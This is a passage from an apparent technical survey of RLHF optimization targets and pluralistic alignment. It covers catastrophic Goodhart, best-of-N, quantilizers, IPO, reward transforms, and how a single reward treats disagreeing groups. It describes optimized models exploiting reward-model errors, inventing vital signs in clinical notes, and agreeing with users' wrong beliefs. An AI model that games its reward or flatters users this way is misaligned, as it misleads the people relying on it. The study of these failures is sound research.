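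The proof constructs such a policy by making very high-scoring answers slightly more common. For example, suppose a reference answer scores above t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. A policy could raise the probability of scores above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ and otherwise match the reference. Those answers score 1.5 million on average, so the policy's average reward rises by 15, while its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.0003.

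True quality hardly changes. If it is normally distributed under the reference policy, a divergence of 0.0003 can raise its average by at most 0.024 standard deviations. A higher threshold makes the divergence and the possible gain in quality even smaller, while the policy can keep the same gain in measured reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it.

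The theorem doesn't show that training would find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, perhaps with real gains in quality. They are more pessimistic about runs that adjust β to hold the divergence at a chosen level, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat were roughly normal, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences and found one that scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models,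 but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for answers within one standard deviation of the average its error has a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet a score of 6 requires either an answer six standard deviations above average or a 2.5-standard-deviation error on an answer one above average, and the second is far more common. However hard a developer optimizes, average quality then approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre answers the best ones still need the smallest errors.)

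### Taking the best of N

Best-of-N sampling needs no training. The developer draws N answers from the reference policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the distribution of the returned answer.

Let F(y) be the rank of answer y, meaning the probability that an answer from the reference policy scores no higher than y. If rewards are continuous, the ranks of the N draws are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The highest rank is below s with probability s^N, because all N draws must be below s. Differentiating gives a density of N·s^(N−1), so the target is

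π_N(y|x) = N · F(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y|x).

The factor N · F^(N−1) never exceeds N. Its logarithm, averaged over the chosen answers, is the KL divergence from the reference. Since log F averages −1/N under this target,

KL(π_N‖π_ref) = log N − (N−1)/N.

Researchers often used this formula as if it were exact for language models. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound when rewards are not continuous. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the N draws are unlikely to repeat an answer, as with most long texts.

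With a finite set of answers, the probability of each reward level is F^N − G^N, where G is the probability of scoring strictly lower. In the four-answer example with N = 4, A gets 0.6⁴, or 0.13. B and C together get 0.95⁴ − 0.6⁴, or 0.68, split in their reference ratio into 0.49 for B and 0.20 for C. D gets the remaining 0.19. The true divergence is 0.50, compared with 0.64 from the formula.

Best-of-N is still a Boltzmann target, because F^(N−1) equals exp((N−1) · log F). The reward is log F and β is 1/(N−1). Since log F is the logarithm of the raw reward's rank, a huge score has no more effect than one just above all the others.

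The difference is clearest when both methods give D the same probability. In the original example, the Boltzmann target at β = 0.25 and best-of-N with N = 42 both give D 88%. If the gibberish answer is then added, the Boltzmann target gives it 74%, but best-of-42 gives it only 42 in a million whether the reward model scores it at 5 or at 5,000.

Best-of-N also tends to be a mild form of optimization. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-N approximates the ordinary Boltzmann target, and gives a formula for the matching β. If rewards have a standard deviation of σ, four samples correspond to a β of about 1.24σ and a thousand samples to about 0.32σ. Reaching 0.1σ would take more than 10²³ samples, so some of the method's safety comes from how many samples it needs to optimize aggressively.

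Best-of-N sampling generates N answers for every one the user sees. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) instead trains a model to imitate the best-of-N distribution, and reports high win rates with little change in other properties of the text.

### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed a more explicit guarantee in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's answers by measured reward, keeps the top answers that together hold a fraction q of the policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. It resembles a filter with a reward threshold, except that the developer sets the fraction to keep rather than the minimum reward.

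Since the kept answers have total probability q, rescaling multiplies each one's probability by 1/q. For any non-negative cost c(y), therefore,

E_π[c(y)] ≤ (1/q) · E_π_ref[c(y)].

If the reference policy causes some harm once in a million answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 causes it at most four times in a million. The bound holds even for harms the developer never thought of, and even if the reward model scores harmful answers higher than harmless ones.

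In the four-answer example, the quantilizer with q = 0.25 gives B a probability of 57%, C 23%, D 20% and A 0%. Its average reward is 1.20, compared with 1.06 for the best of four. Both methods can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of four, and the quantilizer has the highest average measured reward possible under that limit.

Best-of-N is a quantilizer whose threshold changes with each set of draws. Given the second-highest reward among the N draws, the winner is a random sample from the reference model's answers that score above it.

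Neither method can improve real quality when heavy-tailed errors dominate the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. A very small q or a very large N would therefore give answers that score extremely well but are no better on average than ordinary ones.

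The guarantee also weakens when a model acts repeatedly. If a conversation has 20 turns and the developer applies q = 0.25 separately to each turn, the probability of a particular conversation can grow by a factor of 4²⁰, about a trillion. Keeping the limit at a factor of four would require ranking whole conversations.

### Exponentiating a win rate

Azar and colleagues' identity preference optimization (IPO), from 2023, replaces the reward with a probability of winning. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, the objective is the chance that people prefer the model's answer to one from a fixed policy μ, minus τ times the KL penalty. Its solution is

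π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(w(y)/τ), where w(y) = E_{y'∼μ}[p(y ≻ y')].

Here w is the win rate, p(y ≻ y') is the probability that people prefer y to y', and τ plays the role of β. This too is a Boltzmann target. Since w lies between 0 and 1, the odds between two answers can't change by a factor of more than e^(1/τ).

Azar and colleagues were concerned about nearly unanimous preferences. If every labeller chooses y1 over y2, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when the reward gap is infinite. DPO then pushes the probability of y2 toward zero whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted in this way and IPO did not.

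Under IPO the same unanimous preference has a finite effect. Training compares how much more the new policy favours the preferred answer than the reference policy does,

h = log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) − log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ),

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the other one. The loss is (h − 1/(2τ))². If a share p of labellers prefers y1 and the rest prefer y2, the average loss is smallest when the log-odds of y1 over y2 rise by (p − ½)/τ. A 60% preference raises them by 0.1/τ and a 99.9% preference by 0.499/τ, about five times as much. With Bradley–Terry rewards, the 99.9% preference has 17 times the effect of the 60% one.

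The calculation assumes several labels for each pair. Many datasets have only one, so a flexible model could fit a gap of 1/(2τ) to every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for this uniform gap, which exaggerates slight preferences and understates strong ones.

The loss also controls less than the formula for the target suggests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that it constrains the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, but not the probability of either one. Training can therefore make both answers less likely and shift probability to text that no labeller has seen.

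### Flattening high rewards

A developer can also keep ordinary RLHF and apply a function to the reward that levels off at high values. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use

r̃(y) = log σ( r(y) − r₀ ),

where r₀ is the reward of an acceptable answer. Well below r₀, the transformed reward rises almost as fast as the original. Well above r₀, it approaches zero and further increases in r hardly matter. No answer can gain more than a factor of 2^(1/β) over one that scores exactly r₀.

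At β = 1 the target is π_ref(y|x) · σ(r(y) − r₀)/Z, which is the Bayesian posterior over answers given that the answer wins a comparison against an opponent with reward r₀.

The transform also changes how rewards combine. Adding the transformed scores for helpfulness and safety gives the logarithm of the probability that an answer passes both tests, if the tests are independent. An extremely high helpfulness score then can't make up for a failure on safety, whereas it could if the developer added the raw rewards.

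The table compares these targets in the four-answer example. The average reward covers only the four original answers. The last two columns show how many responses per million would be the gibberish answer if the reward model scored it 5 or 20.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Gibberish, scored 5 | Gibberish, scored 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.312 | 0.125 | 0.461 | 1.36 | 3,709 | over 999,999 |
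| Best of 4 | 0.130 | 0.489 | 0.196 | 0.185 | 1.06 | 4 | 4 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 0 | 0.571 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 1.20 | 4 | 4 |
| IPO against π_ref, τ = 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.347 | 0.139 | 0.429 | 1.34 | 51 | 58 |
| Log-sigmoid, r₀ = 1, β = 0.25 | 0.080 | 0.398 | 0.159 | 0.363 | 1.28 | 24 | 25 |

IPO and the Boltzmann target at β = 0.5 have almost the same average reward, and their distributions are similar without the gibberish. They differ greatly only when an answer has a score far outside the normal range. The formal limit for IPO at τ = 0.1 is a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a bounded target can still allow large changes if τ is small.

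### What a bound costs when the reward is right

The numbers in the table would be the same if the fifth answer were brilliant instead of gibberish and deserved its score of 20. The Boltzmann target would still give this answer almost always, and the bounded targets would almost never give it. A limit that depends only on the score or its rank reduces the effect of some correct high scores as well as mistaken ones.

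How much harm clipping the reward does depends on the task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping the reward to a fixed range would remove any incentive to account for huge gains or losses. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1 without serious harm.

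A bound can also leave the reference model's ranking errors uncorrected. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference makes the worse answer more than e^(1/(2τ)) times as likely as the better one, a model that fits the IPO loss perfectly still ranks the worse answer first. At τ = 0.1, this happens when the ratio exceeds 148. Much larger ratios are common between long responses. A smaller τ would correct more of these rankings but also loosen the limit on the damage from mistakes.

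The drawback of best-of-N is the computation it requires. If the best answer has a reference probability of one in a million, best-of-N needs about 693,000 draws per response to return it half the time. The limited number of draws also caps its win rate against a single reference answer at N/(N+1), as Beirami and colleagues prove, so four samples give at most 80%.

### Strength, shape and a better reward

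Experiments from 2026 give more support to controlling the strength of optimization and correcting the reward than to changing the target's shape. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) comes closest to comparing shapes directly. It examines how much true reward a developer can gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K.

In their mathematical model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and any one prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. They prove that

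average gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The part with K matches the exponential tilt of a normally distributed reward, which raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). This gives a simple case of the square-root growth that Korbak and colleagues did not explain. The part with M limits how much can be learned from the comparisons. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that limit by only 37%. Once K exceeds about log(pM), further optimization mainly exploits errors in the learned reward.

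Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people in their experiments. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons judged by the large model. They then optimized against each small model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest true reward reached at any strength of optimization.

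This peak grew in line with √(log M) under both best-of-N and exponential tilting. For the smallest reward model, a √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation with best-of-N and 99.1% with tilting, and a log M curve fitted almost as well. With noise added to the labels, the √(log M) figures fell to 95.1% and 94.7%, and log M fitted slightly better.

The two methods may reach different peaks despite their similar curves, since each curve has its own fitted height and slope. The experiment also couldn't expose the Boltzmann target's main weakness. Reweighting a pool of 8,192 sampled responses can't multiply any response's share by more than 8,192, which limited both methods, and the pool would rarely contain an error as uncommon as the one-in-a-million gibberish. For errors that appear among a few thousand samples, the results suggest that the number of comparisons and the strength of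 optimization matter more than the choice between the two shapes.

Dandapanthula and colleagues keep the exponential target and try to correct the reward before using it. They assume a developer has a cheap automated judge and can afford a few expert labels. If the experts labelled ordinary outputs of the starting model, they would seldom see the rare outputs that the judge overrates.

Envelope sampling chooses outputs that optimization might make common. For each output, it finds the highest probability under any Boltzmann target whose reward is within a set distance of the judge's scores, then samples outputs in proportion to these maxima. For example, suppose an output has a probability of 1% after optimization against the judge, and its score could be too low by up to 1 relative to the rest. At β = 0.25, correcting the score would raise that probability to 36%, so envelope sampling weights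 the output by 36% instead of 1%.

In the first experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge rewarded notes that included vital signs, even invented ones. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled eight notes in place of physicians, and GPT-5.6 Sol used the labels to revise the judge's instructions. The researchers then trained the note-writing model with DPO.

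| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rated by GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary outputs | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the notes were hardly better than before training. The same language model supplied the labels and rated the results, so agreement with real physicians remains untested.

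The second experiment used trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong belief and the judge rewarded agreement. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues computed the Boltzmann target exactly at β = 0.25 and found that it was wrong 37.7% of the time with the uncorrected judge. After 256 labels on ordinary outputs, the error rate was still above 33%, while 256 envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. The target's shape and β stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from correcting the reward in the right places. The method's theory assumes that the true reward is within the chosen distance of the judge's scores, which developers usually can't verify.

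Wang and colleagues use expert labels to set the strength of optimization. They combine models in a weighted product, which they call a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), and choose the exponents that give the highest true reward on a small set of labelled questions.

The first experiment combined LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, with an artificial reward whose accuracy could be varied. It used 200 questions for calibration and about 4,000 others for testing. When the reward's accuracy fell below 40%, roughly the level of guessing, calibration gave it a negative power, because its preferred answer was then more likely to be wrong. When only non-negative powers were allowed, the power fell to zero and the reward had no effect. In this experiment, reducing the reward's strength was enough to make an exponential target safe against a bad reward, but an artificial reward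 of this kind makes many ordinary mistakes and no enormous ones.

Four small language models scored one another's answers to grade-school mathematics questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 20 to 200 candidates per question. A different model generated the candidates in each row. The best-of-N column uses whichever scoring rule performed best.

| Model generating answers | One sample | Best-of-N | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, top score |
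|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing among many candidates, which best-of-N already does. Calibrating the weights and sampling from the exponential target adds at most one point over best-of-N, and does slightly worse than it with Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model. In every row, taking the answer with the highest calibrated score works better than sampling, as expected on problems with a single correct answer.

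## What one reward loses when people disagree

Correcting a reward model with expert labels assumes that each answer has one true reward. If people want different things, an answer can have several true rewards. Training a single reward model then determines how much each person's wishes count, usually by a rule nobody chose.

### Three aims for a divided public

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things a developer might want from a model when people disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The "Overton window" is a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model, when asked, answers faithfully from a particular perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as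 often as a chosen population would.

Only distributional pluralism is a claim about the target distribution. Overton pluralism is about what a response contains, so a model could satisfy it by always giving the same response, as long as that response set out every reasonable view. Steerability is about how answers change when the prompt names a perspective, and it doesn't specify what the model should do when the prompt names none.

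Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that answering in proportion has drawbacks. The model would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer first excluded unreasonable answers. Random variation is also unwelcome in settings such as customer support. Someone must also choose which population the model should match, and there is no obvious choice for a general chatbot. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the question of whose judgements define success from the question of how a model should respond to disagreement.

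### Two groups and a compromise

Suppose 60% of people rate three answers, X, Y and Z, at 3, 0 and 2, and the other 40% rate them at 0, 3 and 2. X and Y could be rival proposals, with Z a compromise between them. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third. The average rewards are 1.8 for X, 1.2 for Y and 2 for Z, so Z has the highest average although neither group rates it highest.

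A developer could average the rewards and exponentiate the result, or compute each group's own Boltzmann target and then combine the two distributions. Averaging the rewards amounts to one particular way of combining the distributions. If group u makes up a share w_u of the population and has rewards r_u, then

π_ref · exp( Σ_u w_u · r_u/β ) = Π_u ( π_ref · exp(r_u/β) )^(w_u),

because the shares add up to one. After rescaling, the right-hand side is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' targets, which statisticians call a logarithmic pool. A linear pool is their ordinary weighted average, Σ_u w_u · π*_u.

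| Target | β | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's own | 1 | 0.705 | 0.035 | 0.259 |
| Minority's own | 1 | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.259 |
| Logarithmic pool (averaged reward) | 1 | 0.361 | 0.198 | 0.441 |
| Linear pool | 1 | 0.437 | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| Logarithmic pool (averaged reward) | 0.25 | 0.302 | 0.027 | 0.671 |
| Linear pool | 0.25 | 0.589 | 0.393 | 0.018 |

Sampling from the linear pool is equivalent to picking a random member of the public and sampling from the model trained for that person's group. As β shrinks, the linear pool approaches answering X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, while the logarithmic pool approaches always answering Z.

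If the developer applies preference matching to the averaged reward, its target is the logarithmic pool with a uniform reference and β = 1, not the linear pool. It would therefore give Z 44% of the time, although only 26% of people would pick Z from the three answers if each group chose in proportion to exp(r).

### What each pool favours

The logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities, so an answer needs support in every group. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one forecaster assigns an event a probability of 0.1% and another assigns it 50%. Their equally weighted logarithmic pool is about 3%, while the linear pool is 25%. A group that strongly dislikes an answer can thus effectively veto it. If the minority rated X at −20 instead of 0, X would fall from 36% to 0.02% in the logarithmic pool at β = 1, but only from 44% to 42% in the linear pool.

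Each pool is also the best compromise by one measure. An identity used in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) implies that the logarithmic pool minimizes Σ_u w_u · KL(π‖π*_u). Multiplied by β, each divergence is a group's shortfall from its own best possible score, so the logarithmic pool minimizes the weighted average shortfall. The linear pool minimizes the sum of the reversed divergences, Σ_u w_u · KL(π*_u‖π). This sum heavily penalizes a policy that almost never gives an answer some group's own model would often give.

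At β = 0.25, both groups get a higher average reward from the logarithmic pool than from the linear pool: 2.25 compared with 1.80 for the majority, and 1.42 compared with 1.21 for the minority. This is a strong argument for the compromise if the model is recommending a policy that everyone must live with. But if the model is supposed to reflect what people think, giving Z 67% of the time misrepresents a public in which hardly anyone would put it first.

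The logarithmic pool also depends on comparing one group's ratings with another's. If the minority doubled all its ratings, X would fall from 36% to 18% in the logarithmic pool at β = 1, but would barely change in the linear pool, where no group can control more than its share of the probability. With Bradley–Terry rewards, a group could gain influence just by choosing more consistently, even if it didn't care more about the outcome.

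In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue for using the average reward. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) ranks the answers the same way for every set of group rewards that fits people's choices. Weighting each person equally then gives the average. The proof covers only ways of merging rewards into one, so it does not rule out merging the groups' policies in a linear pool.

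### Comparisons count wins, not strength

A developer needs to know each group's rewards to average them, but RLHF normally pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. Suppose each person in the example always picks the answer they rate higher. Then 60% choose X over Y, 60% choose X over Z, and 60% choose Z over Y. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.27 for X, 0 for Z and −0.27 for Y, so X ranks first even though Z has a higher average rating.

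This happens because the fit depends only on how often each answer wins. During fitting, every win pushes an answer's reward up by one minus its predicted chance of winning, and every loss pushes it down by that chance. These pushes cancel when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher reward always predicts more wins, so answers with more wins must get higher rewards. If all pairs are equally common in the data, X wins 60% of its comparisons, Z 50% and Y 40%.

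Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The resulting order matches the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters rank it above the others. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the two-group example, the hidden context is the rater's group. It can also be the instructions the rater received or a passing lapse of judgement.

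Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' comparisons therefore teaches the model to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

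More data of the same kind would not help. If the majority in the two-group example rated Z at 1 instead of 2, everyone would make the same choices, but Z's average would drop to 1.4, below X's 1.8. No algorithm can use comparisons alone to tell these two populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can avoid this problem, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who choose with some randomness.

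Randomness in people's choices can still reveal something about how strong their preferences are, because people make more mistakes when two answers are close. If each group in the example followed the Bradley–Terry model, Z would win 57% of its comparisons and X 54%, so the reward model would rank Z first, as the average does. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the two rankings always agree if, roughly, people's deviations from the average rating are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The example violates this condition, because the groups differ by 3 points on X and on Y but agree about Z.

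Counting wins favours compromises in some cases and works against them in others. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader. The first rates long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second rates short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third rates medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so the reward model ranks them first.

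The ranking can also depend on which answers are in the dataset, since an answer ranks higher if it is often compared with answers that people like less. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car. When alternatives were sampled evenly, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, but "not at all likely" had the highest average of the rewards they estimated for political groups. A modest change in the sampling changed the Borda winner.

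Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the minority in the two-group example claimed to prefer Z to Y, Z would win 70% of its comparisons and overtake X. The minority would then get an answer it rates 2 instead of one it rates 0.

At β = 0.1, the fitted rewards give X 93% of the probability, Z 6% and Y 0.4%. The answer that 40% of the public like best almost disappears, even though the reference model was neutral and the data were unlimited.

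Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for such effects in HH-RLHF, where some labellers compared replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 4% of the time, and one trained on both kinds did so 25% of the time. Merging the two standards without recording which one each labeller used therefore made the reward model favour harmful answers more often. The test doesn't establish that the Borda count in particular caused this, since averaging two conflicting scores could have a similar effect.

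### Majorities that go in a circle

When people fall into two groups that each rank the answers consistently, the larger group wins every majority comparison. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can form a cycle when there are three groups. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, 35% rank them Y, Z, X, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. Then 65% prefer X to Y, 75% Y to Z, and 60% Z to X.

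No reward function can represent this cycle, because X would need a higher reward than Y, Y a higher reward than Z, and Z a higher reward than X. The Bradley–Terry fit gives rewards of about 0.07 for X, 0.13 for Y and −0.20 for Z. It predicts that 52% of people will choose Y over X, but only 35% do. As β shrinks, the Boltzmann target approaches always choosing Y, although nearly two thirds of people prefer X to Y.

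A different reward would not solve the problem, because whichever answer the policy settles on, a majority prefers another. If the three groups were equally large, all three fitted rewards would be equal and the target would be the reference policy at every β, even though in each pair, two thirds of people preferred the same answer. To give such majorities any influence, a developer has to build the target from the comparisons without first turning them into rewards.

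### How much a group can lose

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) state an impossibility result for training with a single reward in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between two scores under that group's own reward, with the KL penalty included. One is the best score any policy can reach, and the other is the score of the policy trained on the combined reward. Their theorem says that

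gap ≥ λ · ε · (1 − η) / (64 · β² · L · D²),

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its choices are. The other constants describe the reward model and the policy. D limits the size of the features from which the reward model computes its score, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and L is a smoothness constant. The bound rises as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

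The theorem assumes that rewards are a linear function of fixed, bounded features and that each group follows the Bradley–Terry model. It also requires the group to differ from some other group more than any remaining group does. Otherwise, ε is not positive and the bound is empty. The most doubtful assumption is that one reward function can reproduce the whole population's choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model. If both groups in the two-group example follow the model, 48.6% of people choose X over Z and 63.6% choose Z over Y. A single reward would then imply that 62.3% choose X over Y, but only 59.1% do.

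In the two-group example, the averaged reward at β = 1 gives a gap of 0.33 for the majority and 0.82 for the minority. If the minority were only 10% of the population, its gap would be 1.73. These results support the direction of the theorem without relying on its assumptions.

But no single policy can bring both gaps to zero, because the two groups' targets differ. Chakraborty and colleagues recognize that learning a separate reward for each group doesn't remove this conflict. With a single reward, the win counts determine how the loss is divided between the groups. Separate rewards would let a developer measure the gaps and choose how to divide the loss, for example by protecting the worst-off group.

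Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how well a single reward model predicted the choices of two groups with opposing tastes, as the groups' relative sizes varied.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so a two-to-one majority was enough to make the reward model useless for the minority. GPT-4 supplied the ratings, with instructions to prefer different kinds of answer, so the disagreement may be sharper than among real people.

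### Tuned models and surveyed opinion

A distributionally pluralistic model should give each answer in the same proportion as people do in opinion surveys. Researchers often measure the mismatch by total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to make the two distributions identical.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three open models before and after post-training on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. The models answered in their own words as members of the public or of particular groups, and another language model matched each reply to one of the survey's four options. The average distance from the real respondents was 0.25 to 0.27 for the original models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained ones. An even split among the four options would score 0.27, so the original models did little or no better than that on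 this measure, though they did clearly better on one that takes account of how far apart the options are.

Post-trained models often estimate public opinion more accurately than their individual answers reflect it. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for percentages instead of individual replies, post-training reduced the distance in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only this way, had a distance of 0.14. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report a similar contrast in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. On 100 survey questions, GPT-4o had a distance of 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people and 0.22 when it estimated the percentages directly.

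Researchers who claim that a model matches a population therefore need to specify which of the model's distributions they measured. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that the percentages a model states follow the shape of human opinion, while its answer probabilities reflect how it would reply. The most likely answer can differ between the two. Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism in terms of the model's replies.

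Studies that follow a model through its training disagree about how much of the change comes from preference fine-tuning. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from twelve countries. The ratio of simulated to real spread in the answers was 1.22 for the Llama 3.1 70B base model, 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.64 after DPO and 0.60 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Here the loss came before preference fine-tuning began. The models always gave their most probable answer, so the ratio measures differences between simulated people rather than variety across repeated answers to one prompt.

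Jang and colleagues did measure repeated answers, by asking OLMo-2 models to choose options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. The average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Here DPO increased the distance about as much as supervised fine-tuning did. The studies' results may differ because of the models, the tasks or the way answers were chosen, so neither study establishes how much preference fine-tuning contributes in general.

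In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and trained three base models on controlled mixtures of the two sets of answers. Supervised fine-tuning, alone or in any of the combinations with DPO or GRPO that they tried, made the models favour the larger side by more than its share of the data. The main measure counted only each model's most probable answer, which would exaggerate any imbalance, but the pattern remained when they used the full answer probabilities. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the effect.

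The Boltzmann target can't account for the amplification under supervised fine-tuning, which ideally reproduces the proportions in the data. It does help explain another of their findings. They gave Llama-3.1-8B models varying degrees of preference for one party's answers, then trained them further on a balanced mixture. More supervised fine-tuning brought the models close to an even split, while DPO left them near where they started. With balanced comparisons, both sides' answers get equal rewards, so the DPO target keeps the reference model's ratio. At β = 0.1, if the reference model favours one side's answer by 99 to 1, the target is even only when about 61% of the comparisons favour the other side's. Liu and colleagues likewise found that DPO rebalanced the most one-sided models only with a clear majority of opposing answers.

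The concern dates from 2023, when Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with Pew's surveys of Americans. According to Sorensen and colleagues, that study found that models trained to follow human preferences resembled the public less than their base models did. Xiao and colleagues cite it as showing that some models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. Sorensen and colleagues then ran their own tests with questions from international surveys, and the post-trained models were again further from human answers than their base models. Two of those post-trained models, Alpaca and the first Tulu, had only supervised fine-tuning, so a single reward could not have caused the change in them.

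## Targets built from a population's choices

When people want different things, fitting a single reward resolves the conflict by counting how often each answer wins. Other methods build the target from the groups of people who made the comparisons, or from the vote on each pair of answers. The table shows the results of these methods for the two-group example, in which 60% of people rate X, Y and Z at 3, 0 and 2, and the other 40% rate them at 0, 3 and 2. The results are for an even reference policy, a very weak KL penalty, and people who always choose the answer they rate higher.

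| Method | X | Y | Z | Majority's average rating | Minority's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward fitted to all comparisons | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 0 |
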